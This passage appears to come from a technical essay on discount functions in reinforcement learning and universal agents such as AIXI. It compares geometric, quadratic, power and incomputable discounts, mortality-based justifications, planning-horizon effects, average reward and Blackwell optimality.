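The factor Γ can exceed 1 for some actions, provided that the future is still discounted in the long run. Meyer and Epstein had ruled this out because repeating such an action forever would give an infinite or undefined utility. Pitis replies that endless repetition may be impossible. For example, a chess player cannot move the same pawn to the same square on every turn, and so needs no preference about doing so.

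A fixed discount factor can still reproduce the agent's best behaviour. For any γ in [0, 1), Pitis constructs rewards that preserve the original optimal policy and every optimal value. The reward for an action is its optimal utility minus γ times the expected optimal utility of the next state. With γ = 0, the reward is the action's optimal utility, so an agent that considers only the current reward acts optimally. One therefore cannot infer an optimal agent's discount factor from its choices without already knowing its rewards. The construction has limited practical use because the designer must know the optimal utilities beforehand, and the new rewards can misrank suboptimal policies.

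*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) derives a similar formula from preferences over lotteries on finite histories. It adds an axiom about time to the standard axioms for choice under risk. If the agent prefers history A to history B, putting the same transition (an observation followed by an action) before both must multiply the strength of that preference by a factor γ(transition) between 0 and 1. This factor may depend on the transition but not on A or B. If it is 0, as at the end of a game, nothing after the transition matters. If it is 1, the agent does not mind which of two equally likely histories the transition delays.

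Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when the utility of a history equals the reward for its first transition plus the utility of the rest multiplied by a factor γ that depends on that transition. The axioms don't require γ to be constant, so geometric discounting needs that as a further assumption. Learning algorithms such as *AdaGamma* (2026) already use a discount that depends on the state.

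These results also allow discounts that change with age. Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects do not depend on the date or the past, but he notes that adding the relevant parts of the history to the state always satisfies this condition. If the state includes a clock, the quadratic discount fits his formula, with a factor of t/(t+2) at step t.

Universal agents have even more freedom, because their rewards may depend on the whole history. Bowling and colleagues observe that, without their axiom about time, one can define the reward for a transition as the change it makes to the history's utility. The undiscounted sum of rewards then equals that utility. Bowling and colleagues add the axiom so that rewards depend only on the latest transition, but a universal agent does not need this restriction.

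### A constant risk of death

A discount weight can also represent the probability that the agent will still be alive to receive a reward. Lattimore and Hutter mention this as a philosophical justification for geometric discounting. Its premises are:

1. At every step the agent has the same known chance γ of surviving to the next step.
2. Nothing it does affects this chance.
3. It cares equally about all rewards during its life and not at all about what happens after its death.

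To receive the reward at step t, the agent must survive the first t − 1 steps. It does so with probability γ^(t−1), and multiplying all the weights by γ gives the usual γ^t. This discounting doesn't assume impatience, since the agent would value a distant reward as much as a near one if it were sure to receive both.

The first premise requires the agent to be certain of its chance of surviving each step, whatever it experiences. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent has already lived for 1,000 steps. At that survival rate, the chance of living so long is about 1 in 23,000, yet the agent still expects to live for exactly 100 more steps, counting the current one. A universal agent learns about everything else from experience, so this exception needs a defence.

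If the agent does not know its survival chance θ, it should average over the possible values. Let its initial belief have the density 2(1 − θ) on the interval from 0 to 1, which makes low survival chances more likely than high ones. The probability of surviving n times is then

∫₀¹ θⁿ · 2(1 − θ) dθ = 2/(n+1) − 2/(n+2) = 2/((n+1)(n+2)).

The agent must survive n = t − 1 times to receive the reward at step t, so that reward's weight is 2/(t(t+1)). This is twice the quadratic discount 1/(t(t+1)), and doubling all the weights doesn't change any decision. The quadratic discount therefore corresponds to a constant but unknown risk of death.

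With a uniform density, which treats all survival chances as equally likely, the probability of surviving n times is instead

∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n+1).

If an agent's chance θ of surviving each step is drawn from a uniform density, the weights are 1/t, and their sum is infinite. An agent with a given θ lives for 1/(1 − θ) steps on average, and the uniform density puts enough probability near θ = 1 to make the overall average infinite. Under the density 2(1 − θ), the average lifespan at birth is only two steps.

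| Belief about the survival chance | Weight at step t | Chance of surviving the next step, at age t | Expected steps left at age t, including the current one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that it is 0.99 | 0.99^(t−1) | 0.99 | 100 |
| Density 2(1 − θ) | 2/(t(t+1)) | t/(t+2) | t + 1 |
| Uniform density | 1/t | t/(t+1) | Infinite |

The third column of the table follows from Bayes's rule. Each step the agent survives is evidence that its chance of survival is high, so an agent that starts with the density 2(1 − θ) gives itself a one-third chance of surviving the first step, an 80% chance at step 8 and a 98% chance at step 98. This evidence makes the agent more patient, although its basic concern for future rewards has not changed.

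This learning does not make the agent inconsistent. Let w_t be the probability the agent assigns at birth to being alive at step t. If it is alive at age k, it assigns probability w_t/w_k to being alive at a later step t, so its weights at age k are its original weights all divided by w_k. Lattimore and Hutter proved that discounting is time-consistent if it changes only by such a rescaling. This holds for any initial belief about the risk.

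The derivation is a discrete-time version of Sozou's 1998 argument for the hyperbolic curve. Sozou worked in continuous time with a hazard rate λ, so the probability of surviving for a time τ is e^(−λτ). If λ is unknown and exponentially distributed with mean k, averaging over λ gives the curve 1/(1 + kτ). The case k = 1 matches the uniform density above, because θ = e^(−λ), the chance of surviving one unit of time, is uniform exactly when λ is exponentially distributed with mean 1.

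*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* gives a more general version, in which the hazard rate follows a Gamma distribution with shape α and rate β. The probability of surviving for a time τ is then 1/(1 + τ/β)^α, and an agent that has survived that long expects a hazard rate of α/(β + τ). Setting β = 1 and τ = t − 1 gives the weights t^(−α), the power discount. If α is greater than 1, expected total reward is finite for every bounded reward function. If α is 1 or less, it is infinite whenever rewards stay above some positive level. This includes Sozou's original curve, which has α = 1.

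The long-run shape of the discount therefore depends on the probability the agent initially assigns to being almost immortal. An agent that assigns very little must be impatient at first, but it keeps learning and looks further ahead as it ages. One that assigns more may have no finite value to maximise. The argument from mortality leads to geometric weights only for an agent that is certain of its risk of death, and the theory of universal agents does not specify what an agent should believe about that risk.

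The other premises also have limits. Many agents can lower their own risk of death, but a fixed sequence of discount weights doesn't reflect that reduction. If the environment already includes the possibility of death, discounting for mortality counts the same risk twice.

### Contraction, clocks and variance

Much of the appeal of the geometric discount in practice comes from the ease of computing with it. As an argument about which discount an agent should have, this needs three premises:

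1. Designers must compute the agent's plans or have it learn them from data.
2. The standard methods for doing so work best with geometric weights.
3. An agent should have the discount that makes it easiest to build.

The methods rely on the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state as the best available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the expected value of the next state. A program can start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side and use the result as its next guess. If two guesses differ by at most D, their updated versions differ by at most γD, because the guess appears only in the term multiplied by γ. This makes the update a contraction, so repeating it brings every starting guess to the same solution. From any guess in the possible range, 44 rounds are enough to bring the error below 1% of the largest possible value if γ = 0.9, and 459 rounds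 if γ = 0.99.

Under both the quadratic and hyperbolic discounts, the one-step factor approaches 1, so no fixed fraction of the error disappears in every round. This is a problem for the standard proof and for programs built on it, but values remain well defined because the product of the factors still approaches zero. The definition of AIXI is unaffected, since its optimal policy exists for any summable discount.

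Geometric weights also let an agent in a Markov decision process choose its actions without tracking time. The problem that remains after any number of steps is a scaled copy of the original one, so the best action depends only on the state. An agent with quadratic weights also needs to know its age. But a constant discount factor isn't necessary for this. Pitis proves that whenever an optimal policy exists under his axioms, there is one that depends only on the state, even if the discount factor varies from state to state. A universal agent doesn't benefit from this property anyway, since it can already tell its age from its history.

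Lower variance is an advantage of short horizons, whether or not the discount is geometric. If each reward varies independently with variance σ², the geometrically discounted sum has variance σ²/(1 − γ²), which is about 5σ² for γ = 0.9 and 50σ² for γ = 0.99. An agent that compares total discounted rewards therefore needs nearly ten times as many trials with the higher γ to detect that an action adds a fixed amount to the immediate reward. Moghimi and colleagues also note that learning becomes slow and unstable as γ approaches 1.

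### Planning with a smaller discount factor

An agent with little data may get more reward by planning impatiently, even when that reward is judged by a patient standard. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang et al., 2015) explains this for agents that estimate a model of the environment from data and then plan as if the model were correct. A shorter horizon reduces the number of policies that could come out as best, so there are fewer ways for errors in the model to lead the agent to a bad policy. Simpler statistical models sometimes predict better than complicated ones for the same reason.

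An example shows both the benefit and the drawback. An agent must choose once between two actions, and its designer discounts rewards with γ = 0.99. Action A gives a reward of 1 at each of the first ten steps, while action B gives nothing during those steps. After that, each action leads permanently to either a good place, with a reward of 1 at every step, or a bad place, with no reward. The agent has seen several trials of each action and treats the fraction that led to the good place as the true probability for that action.

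The table gives the average reward the agent loses by sometimes choosing the worse action, always discounted with the designer's γ of 0.99.

| True chance of the good place | Trials of each action | Average loss, planning with γ = 0.99 | Average loss, planning with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% after A, 50% after B | 10 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 50% after A, 50% after B | 100 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 40% after A, 60% after B | 10 | 3.4 | 8.5 |
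| 40% after A, 60% after B | 100 | 0.7 | 8.5 |

If the actions lead to the good place equally often, A is better because of its early rewards. The agent that plans with γ = 0.99 sometimes takes B instead because B happened to do better in the trials, while the agent that plans with γ = 0.9 always takes A. If B leads to the good place more often, the γ = 0.9 agent is always wrong. More data helps the γ = 0.99 agent in both cases but doesn't change the γ = 0.9 agent's choice.

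*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit et al., 2020) proves that, for several methods that learn values directly from experience, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the quantity the algorithm minimises. In the paper's experiments, the benefit of a lower discount factor depended strongly on the amount of data, how the data was distributed over the states and how quickly the environment mixed the states.

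Reducing the discount factor is a crude way to allow for an agent's ignorance. Planning with 0.9 instead of 0.99 is the same as keeping 0.99 and adding an imaginary 9% chance that the world ends at each step, since 0.9/0.99 is about 0.91. This imaginary risk stays the same however much data the agent has, whereas a sensible allowance for ignorance would shrink. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (2024) identifies a related defect in agents that plan with an estimated model. For these agents, a lower discount factor acts like a prior belief that is stronger for actions with more data, so it works badly when some actions have far more data than others.

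Planning with a smaller γ cannot raise AIXI's expected value. AIXI already accounts for its ignorance by averaging over all computable environments, and by definition no other policy has a higher expected value under that average and AIXI's own discount. A smaller γ may still improve results in a particular environment, or help a practical approximation of AIXI that cannot compute the full average.

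### A tool or a statement of value

The discount an agent uses in planning can differ from the one that defines its goal. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the designer would change the discount if data and computing power were unlimited. A designer who uses γ = 0.9 only because 0.99 makes learning unstable would switch to 0.99, but one who uses it because later rewards matter less to them would keep 0.9.

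Confusing the γ used in training with the γ that defines the agent's goal can distort that goal, because values are sensitive to small changes in γ. Pitis points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. A designer who adjusts γ to make training work, and then judges the result by the same γ, has also changed the standard of success.

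The premise that an agent should have the discount that makes it easiest to build is false as it stands. Convenience is a good reason to use geometric weights inside a planning method, but it does not show that the agent's goal should contain them. Moghimi and colleagues prove a bound on the loss from switching to geometric weights beyond some planning horizon, so a designer can put a power discount in the agent's goal and still approximate the distant future with geometric weights.

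## Discounts that look further ahead as the agent ages

The usual reason for choosing a power discount is that a geometric agent is too short-sighted for some tasks, however large γ is. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which proposes a mathematical definition of machine intelligence, compares two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 at every step. The other explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step on average, and then earns 1 at every step. After 100 steps the first agent has a total of about 90 and the second has 36, but the second overtakes the first at about step 640 and stays ahead.

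For an agent choosing between these two courses, exploring is better only if more than 87.5% of its remaining weight lies beyond the 80 steps. A geometric agent meets this condition only if γ is above about 0.9983, whatever its age. Under the quadratic discount, the fraction beyond the 80 steps at age t is t/(t+80), so the agent explores from age 561 onwards.

A designer could set γ to 0.999, but the agent would then refuse an exploration that takes 800 steps on the same terms. Hutter objects more generally that for every horizon, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He adds that the designer has to fix γ in advance with nothing to guide the choice, and that raising γ over time makes the agent inconsistent.

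The quadratic agent also has a finite horizon, so at every age some tasks are too long for it. But its horizon grows as it ages, so any given task eventually fits within it. This helps only if the opportunity is still open by then.

### The unit of time hidden in γ

Suppose a robot acts once a second with γ = 0.99, so half of the weight it gives to future rewards lies within the next 69 seconds. If an engineer speeds it up to two actions a second and leaves γ at 0.99, half of the weight lies within about 35 seconds, and the robot becomes more short-sighted. To keep the robot's preferences the same, the engineer must change γ to √0.99, or about 0.995, so that two half-second steps together reduce a reward's weight by 1%.

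A discount factor of 0.99 means nothing until someone specifies the length of a step. Geometric discounting is still coherent, since one can convert any discount function to new units. But Hutter objected in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) that weights of the form e^(−λk) introduce an arbitrary time scale, 1/λ.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), economists treat the discount factor as a basic feature of a person's preferences, whereas in reinforcement learning it is often a setting for the user to tune. Economists can therefore look to people's preferences for its value, but AIXI has no preferences over time until someone gives it a discount function.

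The weights t^(−2) need no conversion when the length of a time step changes. If every step is split into two, the reward that came at step t now comes at step 2t, and its weight is (2t)^(−2), a quarter of what it was. All the weights shrink by the same factor, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

### Hutter's case for the quadratic discount

Hutter recommends the quadratic discount because it is summable and time-consistent, and because the designer does not have to choose a lifetime or a time scale. Its horizon is proportional to the agent's age. Hutter compares this to people, who at age k years usually plan no more than about k years ahead.

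An unknown but constant risk of death also leads to quadratic weights, and power discounts are the boundary case in Hutter's comparison of discounted and average reward. However, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows that whether an agent can meet a certain standard of learning depends on the discount, and that the quadratic discount is an unfavourable case. *Universal Intelligence* calls the quadratic discount more promising than the geometric one, but ultimately prefers to limit the total reward that an environment can give.

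The comparison with people is loose, since it fits a 30-year-old better than a 90-year-old. Chichilnisky (2013), in *Sustainable Development*, cites experimental evidence that people discount less between one period and the next when both are further away. She likens this to the Weber–Fechner law, which describes a similar pattern in how people respond to changes in loudness. Power weights have this shape, because t^(−β) falls by a fraction of about β/t from one step to the next. But Chichilnisky measures distance from today, whereas Hutter measures it from the agent's first step, so this evidence supports the shape of Hutter's discount but not its starting point. An agent that restarted the curve every day would be inconsistent.

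*On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy* (2025) describes how an agent with power weights behaves when it can repeatedly choose between a quick action with a small reward and a slow action with a large one. If the exponent is above 1, the agent starts with the quick action and later switches to the slow one. With fixed calendar weights, the agent plans this switch from the start, so it is not changing its mind when it switches.

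### From a change of unit to a power law

The power law is the only kind of discount that ignores the choice of unit, provided that the weights never increase. Let D(t) be the weight of step t, scaled so that D(1) = 1. Suppose that multiplying every date by the same whole number c never changes the agent's ranking of two rewards. The agent prefers a reward of r at step s to a reward of 1 at a later step t if r is greater than D(t)/D(s). For the ranking to survive for every r, this ratio must stay the same:

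D(ct)/D(cs) = D(t)/D(s).

Setting s = 1 gives D(ct) = D(c) · D(t). Then D(4) = D(2)², D(8) = D(2)³ and so on, so D(2) determines the weight of every power of 2.

For any other step n, take a large power n^k and find the m for which 2^m ≤ n^k < 2^(m+1). Since the weights never increase, D(n)^k lies between D(2)^(m+1) and D(2)^m. Now take the k-th root and let k grow. The ratio m/k approaches log₂ n, so

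D(n) = D(2)^(log₂ n) = n^(−β), where β = −log₂ D(2).

If step 2 has a quarter of the weight of step 1, then β = 2. If weights could increase from one step to the next, one could choose the weight of each prime-numbered step separately and, for example, give step 3 less weight than step 5.

Shift-invariance, the condition behind the geometric discount, has the same form, except that c is added to t instead of multiplying it: D(t + c) = D(t) · D(c), counting from step 0 with D(0) = 1. Moghimi and colleagues describe exponential weights as the family in which the relative weight of two steps depends only on the gap between them. Under a power law, the relative weight depends only on the ratio of the two step numbers. A power discount is therefore a geometric discount on a logarithmic time scale, where steps 10, 100 and 1,000 are equally spaced. With β = 2, each tenfold increase in the step number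 divides the weight by 100.

Both conditions leave one number to choose: γ, which must be below 1, or β, which must be above 1 for the weights to have a finite sum. *Proportional Discounting of Future Costs and Benefits* (1995) derives another one-parameter family from a condition on social preferences, with weights of the form b/(b + t). Its parameter b is a length of time, so it depends on the unit as γ does. The exponent β is a pure number, but it makes an enormous difference:

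| Exponent β | Steps that hold half of the remaining weight, as a multiple of age |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 0.4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | about 1,000 |
| 1.01 | about 10³⁰ |

The table applies to agents that are already fairly old. Hutter's comparison with people suggests a multiple of about 1, which gives β = 2, but this is a rule of thumb about a species with a limited lifespan. He accepts in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that any multiple far from 1 would itself need justification.

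We also can't choose a discount by picking the most far-sighted one, because there is always another that looks further. For any discount with remaining weight Γ_t, we can define a new one with remaining weight √Γ_t. The new discount loses half of its remaining weight only when the old one has lost three quarters. For the quadratic discount, where Γ_t = 1/t, this raises the half-weight horizon from t to 3t, and taking the square root again raises it to 15t. If a program can compute the old weights, it can also compute the new ones to any precision, so no computable discount is the most far-sighted.

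### Weights that no program can compute

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* avoids this by using an incomputable discount. It gives step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the number k. AIXI uses the same measure of simplicity to weight environments. The programs are written in a language where no program is the beginning of another, so a sequence of coin tosses can begin with at most one of them. The chance that it begins with a given program of length n is 2^(−n), so the weights add up to at most 1.

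Most numbers have no description much shorter than their binary digits, so most steps k have a weight of at most 1/k. But some distant steps have simple descriptions. For example, a short program can output 10^100, while most numbers of about that size need programs of more than 300 bits, so step 10^100 has far more weight than most steps around it.

These simple but distant steps make the horizon so long that no computable function can bound it. Suppose a program could compute a function f such that at least half of the weight remaining at any age t lay within the next f(t) steps. We could then start at step 1, jump ahead f(1) steps, apply f again at the new step, and so on. Each jump would at least halve the remaining weight, so at most 2^(−n) would remain after n jumps. But a program can compute the step reached after n jumps from n, and describing n takes only about 2 log₂ n bits, so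 that step alone has a weight of at least some constant divided by n². This exceeds 2^(−n) once n is large, which is a contradiction.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours this discount because a designer can use it to imitate any more impatient one. Under this discount, the weighted reward at step k can be at most 2^(−K(k)). A designer who wants geometric discounting can keep the weighted reward below cγ^k, which is within that limit if the constant c is small enough. The reverse is impossible, because an agent with geometric weights would need ever larger rewards to care about the distant future, and rewards cannot exceed 1.

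The drawback is that no program can compute the weights. A program can run every possible program in parallel and record the shortest one found so far for each number. This gives lower bounds that rise towards the true weights, but there is no way to tell how close they are. AIXI itself is already uncomputable, but these weights also make it impossible to calculate the value of a finite plan in a known environment, which can be done with geometric weights.

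The weights also jump up and down from step to step. The agent prefers a reward at step 10,000,000 to the same reward at most of the seven-digit steps before it, only because 10,000,000 is easier to describe. The exact weights also depend on the choice of programming language, although AIXI's beliefs already depend on that choice.

Hutter has thus recommended two different discounts. He advocates the quadratic one in his 2006 paper. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, he grants that a horizon proportional to age might be enough for every practical purpose, but he is uncomfortable building any such limit into the theory.

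### When does the clock start?

Power weights avoid a special unit of time, but they give special importance to the agent's first step, which makes young agents extremely impatient. At step 1, the quadratic discount puts half of its weight on the first reward and 90% on the first nine. Suppose a new agent can take either a reward of 1 immediately and then nothing forever, or nothing immediately and then 0.9 at every later step. The first option has a value of 0.5 and the second 0.45, so the agent takes the immediate reward. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.01 and 0.89, so a geometric agent waits. The quadratic agent is therefore most willing to enter a trap at the start, when it knows least about its environment.

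A designer can prevent this by starting the count at a later number. With the weights 1/((t+99)(t+100)), the agent starts with a half-weight horizon of 100 steps. But the 99 is a time scale, and the quadratic discount was meant to avoid one.

Agents of different ages may also choose differently even if they expect the same future. Suppose each can take a reward of 0.5 now or wait ten steps for a reward of 1. Under the quadratic discount, a ten-step delay cuts a reward's relative weight to about 0.26 for an agent aged 10, so that agent takes the 0.5. For an agent aged 1,000, the relative weight is still 0.98, so it waits.

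This is particularly awkward if the rewards represent benefits to other people. Whether one person's benefit takes priority over another's would then depend on when someone switched the agent on, which has nothing to do with either person. One could reply that if the weights express the agent's chance of survival, the two agents disagree about facts rather than about what matters. But this works only if the rewards stop when the agent does, and benefits to other people often continue after it stops.

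The agents could instead all count from one shared date. They would then agree, but someone would have to choose the date, and that choice would also set their horizons. An agent that starts a million steps after the shared date would start with a half-weight horizon of a million steps.

Resetting the clock causes a further problem. Suppose a quadratic agent aged 10,000 turns down a steady reward of 0.5 to wait 5,000 steps for a steady reward of 1, a plan it values at 0.67. If a technician then sets the agent's clock back to 1 without erasing what it has learned, the value of waiting falls to about 0.0002, and the agent switches to the reward of 0.5 if it still can. A reset makes no difference to a geometric agent.

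AIXI's age is the length of its history, so in the theory nobody can reset its age without erasing everything it has learned. Working systems get restarted and copied, so their designers would have to store the original starting date with the rest of the agent's memory. This is simple, but they could easily forget to do it.

### Simulating a growing horizon

A growing horizon also makes learning and planning harder. Kim and Lee's universal agent learns to predict its total reward over a fixed number of steps, H. Under geometric discounting, a single value of H can cover all but a small fraction of the remaining weight at every age, but no fixed H can do this if the horizon keeps growing.

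Lamont and colleagues encountered a similar limit when they compared geometric, hyperbolic and power discounts in AIXIjs. They used the environment in which their hyperbolic agent endlessly postponed the large reward. At any step, the agent can take a reward of 4, or it can forgo that reward for six steps in a row to earn 1,000.

The agent plans by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. An exploration bonus makes it also try actions it has simulated less often. The planner looked 10 steps ahead and ran 10,000 simulations per decision for the geometric and hyperbolic discounts, and looked 7 steps ahead and ran 100,000 simulations per decision for the power discount.

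The last column of the table uses the paper's discount formulas to compare the two courses over the first six steps. It gives the weighted value of the 1,000, then that of six rewards of 4.

| Discount | What the agent did over 200 steps | Total reward | 1,000 against six rewards of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ from 0.1 to 0.4 | Always took the small reward | 792 | 2 against 6 (γ = 0.3); 10 against 7 (γ = 0.4) |
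| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | Switched erratically | Not given | 31 against 8 |
| Geometric, γ from 0.6 to 1 | Always pursued the large reward | 33,000 | 78 against 10 (γ = 0.6) |
| Hyperbolic, κ below 1.8 | Always pursued the large reward | 33,000 | 111 against 8 (κ = 1.6) |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 1.8 | Kept planning to pursue the large reward one step later | 792 | 100 against 8 |
| Hyperbolic, κ above 1.8 | Always took the small reward | 792 | 63 against 7 (κ = 3) |
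| Power, β = 1.01 | Took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, then pursued only the large one | 15,412 | 164 against 10 |

The rows for the hyperbolic discount follow the conference version by Lamont and colleagues. A larger κ means steeper discounting, but the longer version states the reverse.

By the formulas in Lamont and colleagues' paper, an agent with the power discount should pursue the large reward from the first step, and so should the hyperbolic agents at every κ tested. The last column therefore does not support their conclusion that the agents behaved as the theory predicts, or their use of the power agent as an example of a growing horizon. Even if the large reward came one step later than assumed here, only the comparison at γ = 0.4 would change. The short-sighted behaviour therefore seems to come mostly from the planner or its code.

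The same applies to the endless postponement at κ = 1.8. Pursuing the large reward immediately is worth about 100, while taking one more small reward first is worth about 89. Hyperbolic discounting can cause such postponement in this environment, but a ten-step planner that calculated the values exactly would postpone only when κ exceeded about 8.

An exact calculation would not have been difficult, since two actions over ten steps give only 1,024 possible plans, fewer than the number of simulations. The planner may have made errors because random simulations rarely make six correct moves in a row, leading it to dismiss the large reward too early.

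The planner may also explain why the power agent changed its behaviour late in the run. Lamont and colleagues report that they had to lower this agent's exploration bonus because its discounted values shrink over time. Over the planner's seven-step horizon, the total weight is about 40 times smaller at step 100 than at step 1, while the bonus stays the same. The planner therefore explores relatively more as the agent ages, which could lead the agent to discover the large reward without becoming more farsighted. Dividing the values by the remaining weight would remove this effect.

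The short planning depth would have hidden most of the growth anyway. With β = 1.01 the agent's horizon is astronomically long, but its planner searches only seven steps ahead. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes replacing infinite foresight with a finite search depth as one of the approximations in AIXIjs. By step 100, the power weights fall by only about 5% over five steps, so the agent treats all rewards within the planner's seven steps almost equally. It then behaves much like an agent with a constant seven-step horizon, which is a time-inconsistent form of discounting. To act on a growing horizon, the agent would need a planner whose search depth also grows.

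## Doing without a discount function

Geometric and power discounts both require the designer to choose a number, and a power discount also needs a starting date. An agent without a discount function would avoid these choices, but something else would have to make the values of its policies finite and comparable.

### Average reward over an unlimited life

The obvious substitute is the average. An agent that lives for m steps has the average reward

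U_m = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_m)/m.

If the agent's lifetime is unknown, one can use the limit of U_m as m goes to infinity. This gives every step the same weight and needs no time scale.

Hutter shows how this fails in a close variant of the earlier stopping problem, in which an agent that stops waiting at step k receives (k − 1)/k as its only reward. An agent that lives for m steps does best to stop at step m, so the best stopping step grows without bound as m increases. In the limit the agent never stops and gets nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

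The infinite average can't correct this, because a single payment averages to zero over infinitely many steps and all policies tie. Making the payment permanent breaks the tie but can still leave no best policy. If stopping at step k paid (k − 1)/k at every later step, the average would be (k − 1)/k, so stopping one step later would always be better.

The average also doesn't depend on the rewards in any finite stretch of the agent's life. An agent that earns nothing for a million steps and 1 at every step afterwards has an average of 1, the same as an agent that earns 1 from the start. An agent that maximises the average therefore has no reason to learn quickly. Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, call the criterion "often too asymptotic" and describe the standard fix, which is to compare policies with the same average by the total amount by which their rewards exceed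 or fall short of it, and to break any remaining ties with further quantities of the same kind. This gives early rewards some weight, but it doesn't help in Hutter's example, where the policies all have an average of zero and their totals, (k − 1)/k, again have no maximum.

The long-run average may not exist. Suppose the rewards come in runs of doubling length: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. The average is exactly 1/3 at the end of each run of 0s and close to 2/3 at the end of each run of 1s, so it never settles. A common remedy is to use the lower of the two limits. An agent that does so would swap this sequence for a steady reward of 0.4, but one that used the upper limit would not. Choosing between the limits again means choosing how to compare rewards at different times.

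Practical methods for maximising average reward also tend to reintroduce γ. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) presents an algorithm that learns to maximise average reward by solving a discounted problem with γ close to 1. It relies on an earlier result that the best normalised discounted value differs from the best average by at most (1 − γ) times the span. The span is the largest advantage that starting in one state can have over starting in another. If the span is 50, γ = 0.99 guarantees only a gap of at most 0.5, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires γ = 0.9998. The designer must therefore know roughly how large the span is to choose γ. A universal agent's environments have no common bound on the span, and those with traps also violate Hong and Tewari's assumption that the best average is the same from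 every state.

### When average and discounted value agree

Average reward and discounted value might still agree in the long run, which would make the choice between them less important. Hutter compares U_m, the average reward over the first m steps, with V_t, the normalised discounted value of the rewards from step t onward. He proves that, for every reward sequence, U_m and V_t have the same limit if both limits exist and the discount weights never increase.

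Discount weights that rise and fall can break the equality. If the rewards are 1, 0, 1, 0, … and the discount gives weight only to the even steps, the value is always 0 and the average is 1/2. Hutter also constructs a smoother discount whose weights oscillate ever more slowly around a power law; the limits are then about 0.18 and 1/2.

Whether the limits exist depends on how fast the agent's horizon grows. Hutter measures the horizon with the ratio Γ_t/γ_t, which he calls the quasi-horizon. It is the number of steps the remaining weight would last if every step used as much as the current one.

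| Discount | Quasi-horizon at age t | If the average converges, must the value converge? | If the value converges, must the average converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 1/(1 − γ) | No | Yes |
| Quadratic | t + 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Power | about t/(β − 1) | Yes | Yes |
| Near-harmonic | about t ln t | Yes | No |

For the reward sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …, the average approaches 1/2, but the geometric value does not converge. It is 1/(1 + γ) when the next reward is 1 and γ/(1 + γ) when it is 0, so with γ = 0.5 it alternates between 2/3 and 1/3. The swings are larger if the runs slowly lengthen, as in one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s, and so on. The average still approaches 1/2, but by about step 500,000 the runs are 1,000 steps long, and at the start of a run an agent with γ = 0.99 gives little weight to anything after it. Its value is therefore above 0.9999 at the start of a run of 1s and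 below 0.0001 at the start of a run of 0s. A quadratic agent at the same step has a half-weight horizon of 500,000 steps, which covers hundreds of runs, so its value approaches 1/2.

The quadratic and near-harmonic discounts give different results when rewards alternate between runs of 1s and runs of 0s, each twice as long as the last. A run that starts at step t ends just before step 2t. Under the quadratic discount, that run holds half of the remaining weight. The value is exactly 2/3 at the start of each run of 1s and 1/3 at the start of each run of 0s, so it does not converge. Under the near-harmonic discount, a run starting near step 1,000 holds about 9% of the remaining weight, and one starting near step 1,000,000 holds about 5%. The value therefore averages over more and more runs and approaches 1/2, even though the average reward does not converge.

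Power discounts are the boundary between these cases. The average can converge only if the length of each run becomes a vanishing fraction of the agent's age, and the value only if it becomes a vanishing fraction of the horizon. These conditions are the same when the horizon is proportional to age, as it is for power discounts. If the horizon grows more slowly than age, the condition on the value is stricter, and if it grows faster, the condition on the average is stricter. Hutter proves that these bounds on growth are sharp, meaning that for every non-increasing discount outside them, there is a reward sequence for which only one of the two quantities converges.

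This gives power discounts a special place, but the choice of discount can still affect what an agent does. The theorems compare two measures of one reward sequence, while an agent has to choose between sequences. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a reward of 1/2 at every step and a reward of 1 at every step after a wait of 50 steps. The average and the discounted value both approach 1/2 for the first option and 1 for the second. The theorem holds for each option, yet an agent with γ = 0.95 takes the steady 1/2 because it has to decide before the wait.

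### Letting γ approach 1

Another way to avoid choosing γ is to look for a policy that is best for every γ close enough to 1. This is called a Blackwell optimal policy, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. In the choice just described, waiting is better whenever γ^50 is above 1/2, or γ is above about 0.986. Waiting is therefore the Blackwell optimal policy, and the designer doesn't have to decide between 0.99 and 0.999.

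A Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a Blackwell optimal policy. For each γ, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal, and there are finitely many such policies. As γ varies, the order of any two of these policies' values at a given state can change only finitely many times. As *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) explains, the range of γ from 0 to 1 therefore splits into finitely many intervals, each with one policy that is optimal throughout. The policy for the last interval, which ends at 1, is Blackwell optimal. It also has the highest possible average reward.

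The start of the last segment depends on the environment and can be very close to 1. If the wait is 5,000 steps instead of 50, this threshold rises from 0.986 to 0.99986. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi et al., 2025) points out that for any finite collection of problems, a single γ above the largest threshold works for all of them. But a universal agent faces waits of every length, and no γ below 1 is above all of their thresholds.

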